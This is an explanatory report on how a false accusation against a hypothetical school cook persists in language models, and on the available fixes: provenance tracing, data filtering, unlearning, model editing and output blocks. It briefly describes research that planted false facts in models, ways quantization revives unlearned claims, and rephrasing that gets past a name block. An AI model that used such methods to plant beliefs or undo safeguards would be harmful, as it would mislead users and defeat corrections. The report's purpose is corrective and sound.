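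The formula leaves out corrections, differences in wording and changes in model size. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) sets out a fuller theory, in which each new model trains on a mixture of earlier data and social content that may contain misinformation. In this theory, model quality changes slowly at first, then deteriorates faster once errors begin to spread through the network. However, the theory concerns the general level of error, and its first models learn from mostly clean data, whereas in Tilsby's case the false article is in the data from the beginning.

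### Tests across successive releases

The most direct test would ask successive releases the same questions about the same people, with web search switched off, and compare how often each release makes the false claim. A search found no published study of this kind, and individual complaints can't replace one. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, alleges that Google's Bard made false claims about him in 2023 and that later Google models did so in 2025, but the claims differ in content, so they don't by themselves show persistence.

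*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), the closest study in method, used 248,400 queries over 13 months to test for bias in how commercial models judge pitches for new businesses. The bias appeared in every model and persisted in different forms in their successors. But a general bias can be supported by huge amounts of text, while a claim about Tilsby might depend on a few dozen pages. The study therefore shows that a tendency can persist across releases, but it does not show that a specific accusation can.

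*Auditing a Moving Target* also shows how hard such a test is to run. During those 13 months, companies retired two of the models, removed a third and changed a fourth without renaming it.

Suppose somebody ran the test and found the accusation in 12% of the spring release's answers, 18% of the autumn release's and 25% of the following spring's. If the details matched, this would show persistence but not compounding. The rate could also rise because each release was larger than the last and learned more from the same pages, or because it declined fewer questions. Even matching errors don't always come from an earlier model. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that five models from four companies all invented the same 104 names for software packages.

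To show that earlier releases caused the increase, a researcher would have to find model-written copies of the accusation in the newer training data, then train two otherwise identical models, one with those copies and one without. The developers of an open model such as Olmo 3 could do this on a small scale with claims about an invented cook. Outsiders can't do it for most commercial models because they can't search the training data or repeat the training.

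## Tracing and filtering false claims in training data

A company could keep the false claim about Maureen Tilsby out of its next release by removing the pages that make the claim from its data before training. To find those pages, it needs provenance, the record of which documents a model learned from and which of them bear on an answer.

A company can know which sources its training data came from, which documents in those sources make a false claim, and whether those documents cause the model to repeat it. For example, it might know that the training data include Common Crawl's archive for March 2025, that this archive holds the Harnsey article and eleven other pages accusing Tilsby, and that the model accuses her because of those twelve pages and wouldn't do so without them. Outsiders can usually learn something about a commercial model's sources, but hardly ever anything about the documents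 or the cause.

### What developers disclose about their sources

Some developers publish their training data outright, as the Olmo 3 team did. *Dolma* (2024) documents another open collection, of three trillion tokens.

Commercial developers publish much less. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the model cards for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3, released that November, describe the training data only very briefly. The EU's AI Act already required more by then. In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission asks developers to name every large public dataset they use, describe what their own crawlers collected, and list the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content. Developers don't have to list individual pages, and the AI Office, which enforces the rule, won't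 check whether a model learned from a particular text.

A complete list of domains might well include the Harnsey newspaper, because most websites are much smaller than a newspaper's, but it wouldn't show whether the crawler had collected the article about Tilsby.

So far the lists are incomplete. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names Common Crawl but not which of its archives the company used. It dates OpenAI's own crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so someone else presumably collected the oldest part. The summary gives categories of site, such as "community and general-interest sites", instead of domain names. Anthropic also lists kinds of site for Claude Opus 5, and adds that they include .com, .org and .net addresses. Neither company's list of site types mentions newspapers, although Common Crawl has collected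 many of them.

By August 2026, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most named Common Crawl without giving a version, so nobody could work out which pages they had used. Developers also rarely explained how they keep up with people's requests about their data.

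AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 summaries and believes that another 46 models should have one. Its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. The summary for Apertus, an openly published model, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's got a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5's got a C and a D+. Disclosure may improve, because the AI Office has been able to fine developers since August 2026. But even a summary with top marks would describe sources, not the particular documents where Tilsby's problem lies.

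### Searching the documents

Search tools sort the training data in advance because no program can scan trillions of words for every query about Tilsby. One of them, infini-gram, treats every position in the data as the start of a string and sorts these strings alphabetically. All the strings that begin "Maureen Tilsby stole" are therefore next to each other, so the program can go directly to them and count them.

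*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used this index to trace the answers of OLMo models, the forerunners of Olmo 3. The tool searches the 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train the largest of these models, including its post-training data. From each position in an answer, it finds the longest stretch of words that also appears in the training data. It then keeps the stretches least likely to be there by chance, judging by how common their words are. It keeps 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. For each stretch, it fetches up to ten documents and ranks them by how closely they resemble the question and answer. The search takes about four and a half seconds. "Tilsby" is such a rare word that the tool would almost certainly keep a matching stretch containing her name.

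The tool would work for any model whose developer has the complete training data. Liu and colleagues ran it on a single rented machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk space. OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, so they would need a larger index, but cost probably isn't what stops them from searching their data when somebody complains.

A harder problem is that OLMoTrace finds only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of seven tokens. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 points behind on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked, because each new name broke the match. Prose is different from code, but rewording breaks matches in the same way.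 If the article's claim that Tilsby "stole £6,000 from the staff holiday fund" becomes "helped herself to her colleagues' savings" in the model's answer, the search may find nothing useful.

Searching training data for a person's name also returns passages about other people. Gottesman and colleagues compared ways of finding every Wikipedia passage about a given subject. In the longest lists of results, 84% of the passages found by exact name were about the right subject, but only 27% were when the search also accepted nicknames and ignored capitalization. Their own method, which relies on Wikidata identifiers, stayed above 97%.

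That method took five days on eight powerful processors to label 3.6 billion tokens. At the same rate, labeling 4.6 trillion tokens would take those processors more than 17 years. It would take 8,000 of them about a week, and a leading developer could probably spare that many. But Tilsby has no identifier, so somebody would have to create one and write a description that distinguishes her from every other Maureen Tilsby.

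### Why a matching page may not be the cause

A tool that matches strings of words can't distinguish an accusation from a correction that repeats it. For example, a search for the sentence "Maureen Tilsby stole £6,000 from the staff holiday fund" from the model's answer might find the newspaper's correction, "We wrongly reported that Maureen Tilsby stole £6,000 from the staff holiday fund."

The model may also have learned the claim from retellings that the search missed, and put it in words that happen to match a document the search found. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents their tool finds as causes of an answer, or even as evidence for it.

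A page causes an answer if the answer would have been different, or less likely, without the page. The direct test is to train the model again with the page left out:

influence of a page = chance of the accusation with the page − chance of the accusation without it

By this definition, each page may appear to have little influence when many pages repeat the same story. Suppose 50 pages retell the false story about Tilsby, and the model repeats the accusation in 30% of its answers. Leaving out any one of those pages might lower this to 29.5%, while leaving out all 50 might lower it to 1%. A developer who removed only pages with a large individual influence would remove none of them.

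Nobody will retrain a commercial model to test the effect of one page, so researchers estimate that effect instead. Each document changes the model's weights during training, and an influence function estimates how much that change raised the probability of a given answer. Liu and colleagues think the method requires far too much computation to apply to trillions of tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk cite later work that has used such methods on large language models without retraining them. The two positions are compatible if a developer first uses a text search to find a few hundred candidate pages and then estimates the influence of only those.

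Controlled experiments give firmer evidence, and they are getting cheaper. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten at once by changing 1.8% of a small model's training text, then compared the result with the same model trained on unaltered text. They also checked that the experiments hardly affected one another. A developer could use this method to plant accusations against an invented cook in the training text and measure their effect. This would show how pages like the Harnsey article can affect a model of that size, but not how the Harnsey article affected a model already on sale.

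A developer who wants to remove a false claim doesn't need to know which page caused it. If the developer finds twelve pages that accuse Tilsby, they can drop all twelve from the training data.

### The filters that developers already use

The crudest filter is a list of sites to exclude. OpenAI takes into account site owners' instructions to its crawler and a US government list of websites notorious for piracy. A developer could also block sites that exist to shame people. But blocking the Harnsey newspaper would remove its correction and years of accurate reporting, and copies of the false article from other sites would remain in the training data.

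Developers also remove personal details. OpenAI reports using advanced filters to reduce the personal information in GPT-6 Astra's training data, but it doesn't explain what the filters detect. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* acknowledges that some personal information may remain. A program can recognize a phone number or an email address by its form, but "Tilsby stole the money" has the same form as a sentence about a character in a novel. Replacing every name with a blank would keep the model from learning which cook was accused, but the model would also learn very little about history.

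Like the Olmo 3 team's filters, quality filters don't test whether claims are true. Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* describes two common ones. The first keeps pages that resemble a reference collection, which developers have sometimes chosen by counting upvotes on Reddit. The second drops any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Such a list might remove a lurid accusation, but it would also remove a correction that repeated the listed word.

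A filter for false claims would have to start from published corrections. A program would collect them, identify the person and accusation each one concerns, and search the rest of the training data for pages that still make the accusation. For scientific papers, it could start with Retraction Watch's database. Newspapers seem to have no equivalent, so the program would have to recognize corrections among billions of ordinary pages. Neither OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 mentions such a step. The nearest heading for a defamatory page may be the removal of illegal content, on which Anthropic gives one sentence about "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

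### What happens to a page that its publisher deletes

Deleting the Harnsey article wouldn't remove it from older archives. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), who runs Common Crawl, explains that the foundation can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for a removal, the foundation leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools.

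By Skrenta's own account, an empty search result in Common Crawl's index doesn't show what the archive contains. A tester checking for persistence therefore can't rule out that a model learned from the archive's copy of the Harnsey article just because the index lists no captures of it.

Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that a trade body for American digital publishers demanded in June 2026 that Common Crawl delete member publishers' content from its existing archives. Common Crawl had earlier agreed to remove material from The New York Times and a group of Danish publishers, but The Atlantic found in November 2025 that material from both was still available. Skrenta denied misleading anyone and said the foundation had never claimed that removal was instantaneous or complete.

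Since September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) has published a registry of the legal opt-out requests it receives, to inform developers who use its archives. One entry covers more than 900 news websites, according to Tobitt. Developers can use the registry to filter old archives, but it doesn't remove anything from copies they have already downloaded. Datasets that others have built from the archives, such as FineWeb2, would need separate requests.

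Opting out could even make matters worse for Tilsby. If the Harnsey newspaper blocks the crawler after publishing the accusation but before publishing the correction, the archive will contain only the false story. The newspaper would have blocked it to protect its copyright, probably without considering her.

These procedures are for publishers. Tilsby doesn't own the newspaper's website, so she can't change its instructions to crawlers. Common Crawl's *Privacy Policy* (2023) covers visitors to the foundation's site and has no provisions for people named in the pages it collects. She could write to the foundation's general contact address, or ask the newspaper to make a request on her behalf.

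She could also write to the AI companies. Anthropic accepts requests to delete or correct personal data, but warns that these rights are limited and that correcting a model's answers may not always be possible. It also explains that it may use the same training material again for newer models, and that the needs of future versions help determine how long it keeps personal data. OpenAI's California disclosure offers people the removal of certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, which need not involve the training data at all. (How far European law obliges companies to do more is a separate matter.)

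### A filter for one false claim

Suppose a developer accepts that the accusation against Tilsby is false and tries to filter it out of the training data. The numbers here are invented. Sixty pages contain the accusation. Of these, 36 give her full name correctly and use a word such as "stole" or "theft", nine misspell her name, and 15 word the accusation differently, for example "Mrs Tilsby helped herself to the kitchen staff's savings". Another four pages contain the correction. The data also include 200 pages about other people with the same or a similar name, among them a shopkeeper called Maureen Tilsby who campaigns against shoplifting.

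A narrow filter removes every page that contains both "Maureen Tilsby" and a word for theft. A wide filter also matches misspellings, the surname alone and a longer list of phrases, but keeps any page with a word such as "falsely" or "correction".

| Kind of page | In the data | Removed by narrow filter | Removed by wide filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation, full name and a theft word | 36 | 36 | 33 |
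| Accusation, misspelt name | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Accusation in other words | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Correction | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| About somebody else | 200 | 10 | 70 |
| Total | 264 | 50 | 121 |

The narrow filter removes 36 of the 60 accusations and all four corrections. A model trained on the remaining text would encounter the accusation less often, but nothing in that text would contradict it. Ten of the 50 pages the filter removes are about other people, mostly the shopkeeper, who only complained about thieves.

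The wide filter does better for Tilsby. It leaves ten accusations and three corrections, compared with 15 accusations for each correction before. However, it misses three accusing pages that the narrow filter caught, because they contain sentences like "she falsely claimed to have paid it back", and 70 of the 121 pages it removes are about other people. Gottesman and colleagues' results suggest that this share is realistic, since their searches became much less precise when they accepted more versions of a name.

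A more careful developer would use the wide filter only to find candidate pages, then have a language model read each one and decide whether it contains the accusation against this Maureen Tilsby, corrects the story or is about somebody else. This would cost very little for only a few hundred pages. The model would still make mistakes, especially on short pages that don't mention her town or her job.

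Instead of deleting the accusing pages, the developer could also add a sentence to each saying that the newspaper has withdrawn the story and why. That would preserve the true account and add copies of it. Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, but an amended page would still contain the false version, which their corrected posts did not.

### Whether developers should do it

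The main argument for filtering is that it happens before the next training run, so developers don't have to remove false claims from a release trained from scratch on the filtered text. Filtering also doesn't have to be perfect. Models seldom learn a claim from a handful of scattered pages, so cutting 60 accusations to ten could make a model meaningfully less likely to learn the claim.

Developers reuse old archives, so someone has to keep the filter and rerun it for each release. Filtering web pages also doesn't remove claims that a new model inherits from earlier models through their weights or text they wrote. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. To be sure of removing a claim, a developer would have to filter such text too.

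The most serious objection to filtering is that somebody has to decide what is false. This is easy when the newspaper has published a correction, because the developer only has to trust the newspaper about its own mistake. A court judgment is nearly as good. But if Tilsby has only her own word, the developer cannot check it, and a man with a real fraud conviction could make the same request.

Some people ask for accurate records to be erased. Free Law Project (2018), which publishes American court documents on its free website CourtListener, described receiving a demand under European data protection law to remove a case. If AI developers granted such requests without checking them, later models' training data would contain less information about people who had done harm. It might also contain less about people whom courts had cleared, since court records include acquittals.

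A filter also needs a list of what to look for, and a leaked list of false accusations could seriously harm the people it names. Common Crawl can publish its registry because it names websites, but a public register of individuals would repeat every allegation in one place. Developers could store the entries as hashes, scrambled codes that a program can compare without revealing the original text. OpenAI already lists hash-matching among its tools against illegal content. But changing one letter of a sentence normally changes its whole hash, so a hashed list would catch exact copies and miss the retellings, which probably teach a model the most. Search tools could also expose the people accused. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace could make personal information in the training data easier to find, and an open search for "Maureen Tilsby" would show her neighbours every page in the data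 that accused her.

These objections are strongest against a general filter for false claims about people, which would require developers to judge millions of disputes. They are much weaker against a narrow filter that acts only on published corrections and court findings, checks each candidate page before changing it, and keeps the corrections in the training data. Such a filter could help Tilsby, because the newspaper admitted its mistake. It would not help someone if the newspaper never admitted its mistake, or if the accusation came from the model itself and there is no page to remove.

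## Unlearning, model editing and output blocks

Filtering can keep the false claim about Maureen Tilsby out of a future model, but it doesn't change the release that people are already using. Suppose a company accepts that its spring release produces the false claim that she stole £6,000. It could retrain the model without the pages that contain the accusation. It could adjust the existing weights, either to make the model behave roughly as if it had never been trained on those pages or to overwrite only that claim. Or it could leave the weights alone and block the answer before it reaches the user.

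Researchers have used "unlearning" for all of these. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that it should mean only removing the influence of specified training documents, and that success should be judged against a model retrained without them. Otherwise, a method that merely makes a model refuse a question can get a perfect score for forgetting.

### Retraining without the accusing pages

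To retrain, the developer deletes a forget set (here, the pages that accuse Tilsby) and trains a new model from scratch in the same way as before. The new model can't have learned anything from the deleted pages.

A cheaper method achieves exact unlearning if it produces the same distribution of models as retraining would. The definition refers to a distribution because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. In one common version, for every set S of possible outcomes,

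Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier with one model than with the other. Checking this directly for a commercial model would mean retraining it many times, which is the expense that unlearning is supposed to avoid. According to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), the energy for training a large model can cost several million dollars, so no company is likely to retrain one for Tilsby alone.

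A retrained model can also still accuse her. If the forget set contains only the Harnsey article, and 50 retellings stay in the data, the new model learns the accusation from the retellings. A method that imitated this model perfectly would leave Tilsby no better off. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for reversing the effect of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing everything those examples represent, including what the model learned from documents that nobody listed. Tilsby needs unlearning, and untraining would achieve it only if the developer found every page that accuses her.

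Even then, the retrained model might guess that a cook who looked after money had stolen some. An unlearned model that makes the same guess just as often meets the formal definition of unlearning.

### Lowering the probability of the accusation

Approximate unlearning usually starts from the finished model and trains it a little more, with a different goal. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give a general form. In simplified notation, the algorithm looks for weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

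J(θ) = a·Forget(θ) + b·Retain(θ) + c·Change(θ, θ₀)

In the simplest version, Forget(θ) is the average log-probability the model gives the accusing text. Reducing it makes "Maureen Tilsby stole £6,000" less probable. Retain(θ) is the ordinary training loss, the average negative log-probability, on text the model should still predict well. It rises if the model gets worse at predicting that text. Change(θ, θ₀) measures how far the model has moved from the original, θ₀, and many methods omit it. The weights a, b and c set how much each term counts.

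The forget term can ruin a model if nothing restrains it, because a logarithm has no lower limit. Cutting a sentence's probability from one in ten to one in a thousand lowers its natural logarithm from −2.3 to −6.9, and cutting it to one in a billion lowers it to −20.7. The algorithm therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped repeating the false claim. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cite a test in which this method, known as gradient ascent, destroyed nearly all of a model's usefulness. With a retain term, the model lost 18% of its usefulness.

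Negative preference optimization, or NPO, uses a forget term that weakens as it succeeds:

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the current probability of a piece of forget text divided by its original probability, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. With β at 1, the pressure to reduce the probability further falls from full strength when r is 1 to 18% when r is 0.1 and 2% when r is 0.01. Another method, RMU, trains the model to produce a fixed random pattern of activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) for forget text and to keep its activations for other text as they were.

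All of these methods depend on the retain text. If it contains nothing about the shopkeeper who shares Tilsby's name, or about the other staff at her school, the formula does little to protect what the model has learned about them.

### Overwriting one stored claim

Model editing aims to change a single association, such as the link between Tilsby's name and the theft. The developer first has to find the link, for example by running the model on "Maureen Tilsby is known for", recording the activations, and running it again with her name scrambled so that the accusation disappears. The developer then restores the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the accusation back, the link probably passes through that layer.

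A common approach treats the weights in such a layer as a table of keys and values. The key, k, is the pattern of activations that represents Tilsby. The layer's weight matrix, W, turns it into a value, Wk, from which later layers produce the accusation. The developer works out a different value, v*, that leads to the desired answer, and then makes the smallest change to the matrix that produces it. In its simplest form, the new matrix is

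W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. For any other key, the output shifts in proportion to that key's overlap with k. A key with no overlap, perhaps the one for the Eiffel Tower, gives the same output as before. But the key for another person named Maureen Tilsby may overlap almost completely, in which case the edit would change the model's answers about her too. Practical methods add protection for other keys, but they can't separate two people whom the model represents in the same way.

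Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, an editing method, by planting false facts in models. A developer could use the same method to plant a correction. AlphaEdit often altered only one aspect of a fact. The edited models mostly failed to apply the new fact in related tasks, and they stopped asserting it when challenged. An edited model might therefore answer "no" when a user asks whether Tilsby stole the money, but explain in another answer how the school recovered it from her.

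Training the model on thousands of varied documents about the new fact worked much better. Models trained this way usually kept stating the fact through four rounds of argument with another model, as long as it didn't contradict basic knowledge of the world. A company could write such documents about the bank's mistake in Harnsey. However, the models tended to bring up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions unless the researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each planted document. Without these steps, a chatbot might answer a question about school meals by mentioning that Maureen Tilsby is not a thief, which would not help her.

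### Stopping the answer

The crudest kind of output block is a program outside the model that ends the conversation when a particular name appears. ChatGPT users noticed such filters in late 2024. 404 Media reported that typing "David Mayer", "Jonathan Zittrain" or "Jonathan Turley" anywhere in a conversation produced an error message and ended the chat. Writing "David Mayer" backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it had the same result. The filter stopped the model's output before it reached the user, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

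eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT* (2024) lists three more blocked names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood's may have been the first, since OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false bribery claims about him. In Turley's case, ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a misconduct scandal that never happened, according to TechSpot. OpenAI soon lifted the block on David Mayer, and it is unclear which David Mayer had prompted it.

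The filters worked only in ChatGPT's consumer apps. Willison (2024) pointed out in *3rd December 2024* that OpenAI's API was unaffected. Products built on the API could therefore still pass on whatever the model produced about these people.

A name filter also affects everybody else with the name. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Blocks Certain Names, Raising Concerns Over AI Content Filters* lists teachers and software developers among the people whose work it could disrupt. For example, a teacher with a pupil called David Faber could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Somebody could also put a blocked name in a document to stop a chatbot from processing it. Blocks attract attention too. The one on David Mayer set off five threads in a Reddit forum about conspiracies, and if Tilsby's were the only name in Harnsey that ended a conversation, her neighbours might make their own guesses about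 why.

A narrower block could check each draft answer and stop only those that accuse this particular Tilsby of theft. It would spare the shopkeeper but need a second model to judge the answers, and it would probably miss advice that relied on the accusation without mentioning it.

### What the benchmarks measure

*TOFU* is the early benchmark closest to Tilsby's situation. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had in mind a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. They used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on the result. The models then had to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while still answering questions about the others, real authors and the world.

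Maini and colleagues' main measure of forgetting was the average probability the model gave to several wrong answers to a question, divided by the probability it gave to a reworded right answer. A result far below 1 means that the model still gives the right answer about the invented author a much higher probability. They compared the results with those of a model that had never learned about the authors to be forgotten. None of the four methods they tested made the model forget effectively.

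Developers of a real model have a harder task, because they rarely know every page from which it learned a claim. The *TOFU* models also learned about the authors in a short round of extra training, whereas a model would learn about Tilsby in pretraining. Xu and colleagues' survey describes a newer benchmark, DUAL, that tests these two cases separately.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning on 200 of the most famous people in the world, so its results apply to private people only by analogy. The developer received only a person's name and the model, with no list of training pages. The model wrote text about the person, which served as the forget set, the material to be unlearned. The researchers then asked 13,131 questions about the 200 people, more than half of them worded to get around the unlearning, and 11,379 questions about related subjects. They scored each answer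 from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one.

Training a Llama 3 model to reply "I do not know the answer" cut its score on direct questions from 76.4 to 13.4. Its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7, so the model evidently retained most of the knowledge. NPO did better, reducing the two scores to 21.0 and 33.4, but it also lowered the score on related subjects from 90.7 to 72.6. For Tilsby, the equivalent might be a model that no longer produces the accusation against her but has also lost accurate information about her school.

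*RWKU* has no retrained model for comparison, so Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of how well a method suppresses knowledge. *TOFU* has one, but several later studies that used *TOFU* left out the comparison.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) measures unlearning more carefully than earlier work did. It compares eight methods on ten measures, and their ranking depends on which measures are included. According to Xu and colleagues' survey, one method suppressed the forget set strongly but scored badly on privacy, because the resulting model behaved differently from one that had never seen the text. The method ranked higher without the privacy score. This could matter to Tilsby, because an unnaturally low probability for one accusation might reveal that somebody had asked the company to remove it.

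The best recent methods do less damage to a model's other abilities. ReGLU restricts the weight changes to directions that matter little for the retained text. It reduced a model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology and hacking knowledge to 35.1%, where guessing would score about 25%, and the model kept at least 95% of its general ability. PISCES edits features associated with a concept. Its edits were more precise and harder to reverse than those of the methods it was compared with, but it depends on finding features that isolate the concept. That may be possible for a well-known subject and much harder for a private individual such as a school cook.

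None of the benchmarks covered here involves a false accusation against an obscure real person. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) comes closer by measuring which personal facts 15 models had memorized. Larger models memorized more, as did models asked about people with a greater web presence, but the study included only people in Wikidata, which omits most private individuals.

### How removed claims come back

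A model can pass a forgetting test and still have most of the knowledge it was trained to forget in its weights. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* by training models again after unlearning. Before unlearning, one model predicted the forget set, which consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code, with 78.9% accuracy. Unlearning with a version of gradient ascent cut this to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One more training pass over the forget set brought it back to about 77%.

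That is the worst case, because the model was trained on exactly the text it was supposed to forget. Training on other text also restored the knowledge, but more slowly. The researchers classify forgetting by whether further training can reverse it and whether it harms the model's other knowledge. Tilsby needs the company to remove the accusation permanently without harming the rest of the model, and the researchers found only one case of forgetting that seemed to meet both conditions.

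Compression can also restore unlearned knowledge without further training. To run a model on cheaper hardware, companies and users often round its weights to a small number of possible values, a process called quantization. Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that included some protection for the model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding to 4 bits per weight raised this to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits had little effect.

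Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits can undo unlearning, because unlearning changes each weight very little. In the simplest form of rounding, the gap between permitted values is the largest weight in a group divided by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8, and unlearning moves another weight from 0.320 to 0.314. With 4 bits the gap is 0.1, so both numbers round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits the gap is 0.00625, and the two numbers round to different values.

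Real changes are often much smaller than that. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates them at around a millionth per weight in one Llama model, several hundred times less than the gap between 4-bit values. Knowledge returned after every gradient-based method it tested, but only by 0.06 to 0.07 on its measure, much less than one would expect from Zhang and colleagues' averages. *QUAIL* (2026), a paper on removing misinformation, found that more than 99.9% of weights could round to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

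Researchers have made more progress against this problem than against retraining. *QUAIL* proposes making larger changes to the model's outputs so that they survive rounding, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) takes rounding into account when choosing which layers to change. The forgetting achieved by *KUDA* (2026) largely survived 8-bit and 4-bit rounding. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score for remembered knowledge after 4-bit rounding stayed low for books but rose from about 19 to 29 for news articles, which are closer to the Harnsey case.

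### Silence, a denial or the truth

Most benchmarks count a method as successful if the model stops giving the old answer, but when that answer is a false claim, the answer that replaces it matters just as much.

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 model on false statements about 50 famous people, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela. Each false statement appeared about 60 times. In one version of the experiment, the training cut the model's accuracy on 1,051 facts from 66% to 46%. The researchers then applied unlearning methods to the false documents, without giving the model the correct facts.

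NPO brought accuracy back up to 63%, while gradient ascent lowered it further, to 35%. The table shows what happened to answers that were right before the training on false claims and wrong after it.

| Method | Right answer returned | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |

Gradient ascent usually replaced one falsehood with another. If a developer used it on the claim about the holiday fund, the model might stop generating the accusation that Tilsby was a thief and instead generate one that the school had dismissed her for fraud. The model would still pass a test that searched only for the old accusation.

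NPO's good result is also less encouraging for Tilsby, because NPO can't restore accurate information about Tilsby if the model never had it. It restored facts best when the original model had been good at that kind of fact, such as people's citizenship, and seldom restored harder ones, such as the awards they had received. In another experiment, which resembles the confusion of one person with another, Rezaei and colleagues put the names of five of the famous people into Wikipedia passages about somebody else. Accuracy about the five fell from 67% to 31%, and none of the unlearning methods raised it above 33%.

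Silence is therefore the most that unlearning can reasonably achieve for her. Silence is probably also the best response if a user asks only "Who is Maureen Tilsby?" A denial such as "She is a school cook who did not steal £6,000" would be accurate, but it would introduce the accusation to somebody who had never heard it.

The best answer changes if the user has already read the story and asks whether it is true. Silence would leave the accusation uncorrected, so the model should explain that the newspaper withdrew the report because the bank had made a mistake. Unlearning can't supply that explanation, so the company would have to add it through editing, further training or retrieval. It would also have to teach the model to use the explanation only when somebody brings up the accusation.

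### The four fixes applied to Tilsby

The likely results for the spring release vary by question. They are predictions based on the experiments, since nobody has run those experiments on a case like hers. The retraining row assumes the developer found every accusing page.

| Fix | "Who is Maureen Tilsby?" | "Did she steal the holiday money?" | "Should our cook, Maureen Tilsby, be treasurer?" | Questions about her namesake |
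|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No information, or a guess | No information, or the correction if it stayed in the data | No learned reason to advise against her | Little change |
| Approximate unlearning | No information, or a new false claim | Usually no accusation | May still advise against her | Some accurate answers may disappear |
| Editing | The replacement answer | "No", if the question resembles the edit | May still advise against her | May receive Tilsby's answer |
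| Name block | Error message | Error message | Error message | Error message |

A user could avoid the name block by asking about "the cook at Harnsey school". The model might then repeat the accusation without her name, and local people would still be able to identify her. Requests for advice are the hardest test for methods that change a model's weights, because correcting its direct answers doesn't always correct the decisions that depend on them.

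A company that wanted to help Tilsby quickly could put a narrow block in place on the day she complained, then unlearn the accusation and test the result with all these kinds of question, before and after compression. The block would limit the harm while the slower work went on. (Whether it would also satisfy data protection law is a separate question.)

### What happens at the next release

Suppose the company does all this, and by summer the spring release no longer accuses Tilsby in any test. If the company trains its autumn release from scratch, it starts from random weights, so the repair does not carry over. The training data still include the pages that accuse Tilsby, so the autumn model can learn the claim just as the spring model did.

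If the company instead builds the autumn release on the repaired weights, the new model starts with the repair but may not keep it. A few pages that accuse the person in the new training text could revive a claim that the company had only suppressed. Xu and colleagues conclude in their survey that testing one version of a model is not enough to show that information stays removed after later updates. The last of the seven stages they list for handling a removal request is to repeat the tests after every later change.

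Repeating the repair also gets harder as complaints accumulate. When Jin and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove several famous people at once, the model began to break at 30 people. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* describes similar failures when requests arrived one after another, including some where the model lost general abilities that further training could not restore. A newer method, O³, handles a series of requests better. It keeps its changes in small add-ons to the model and uses a detector that determines which questions activate them, so the detector must keep working for as long as the company uses the model.

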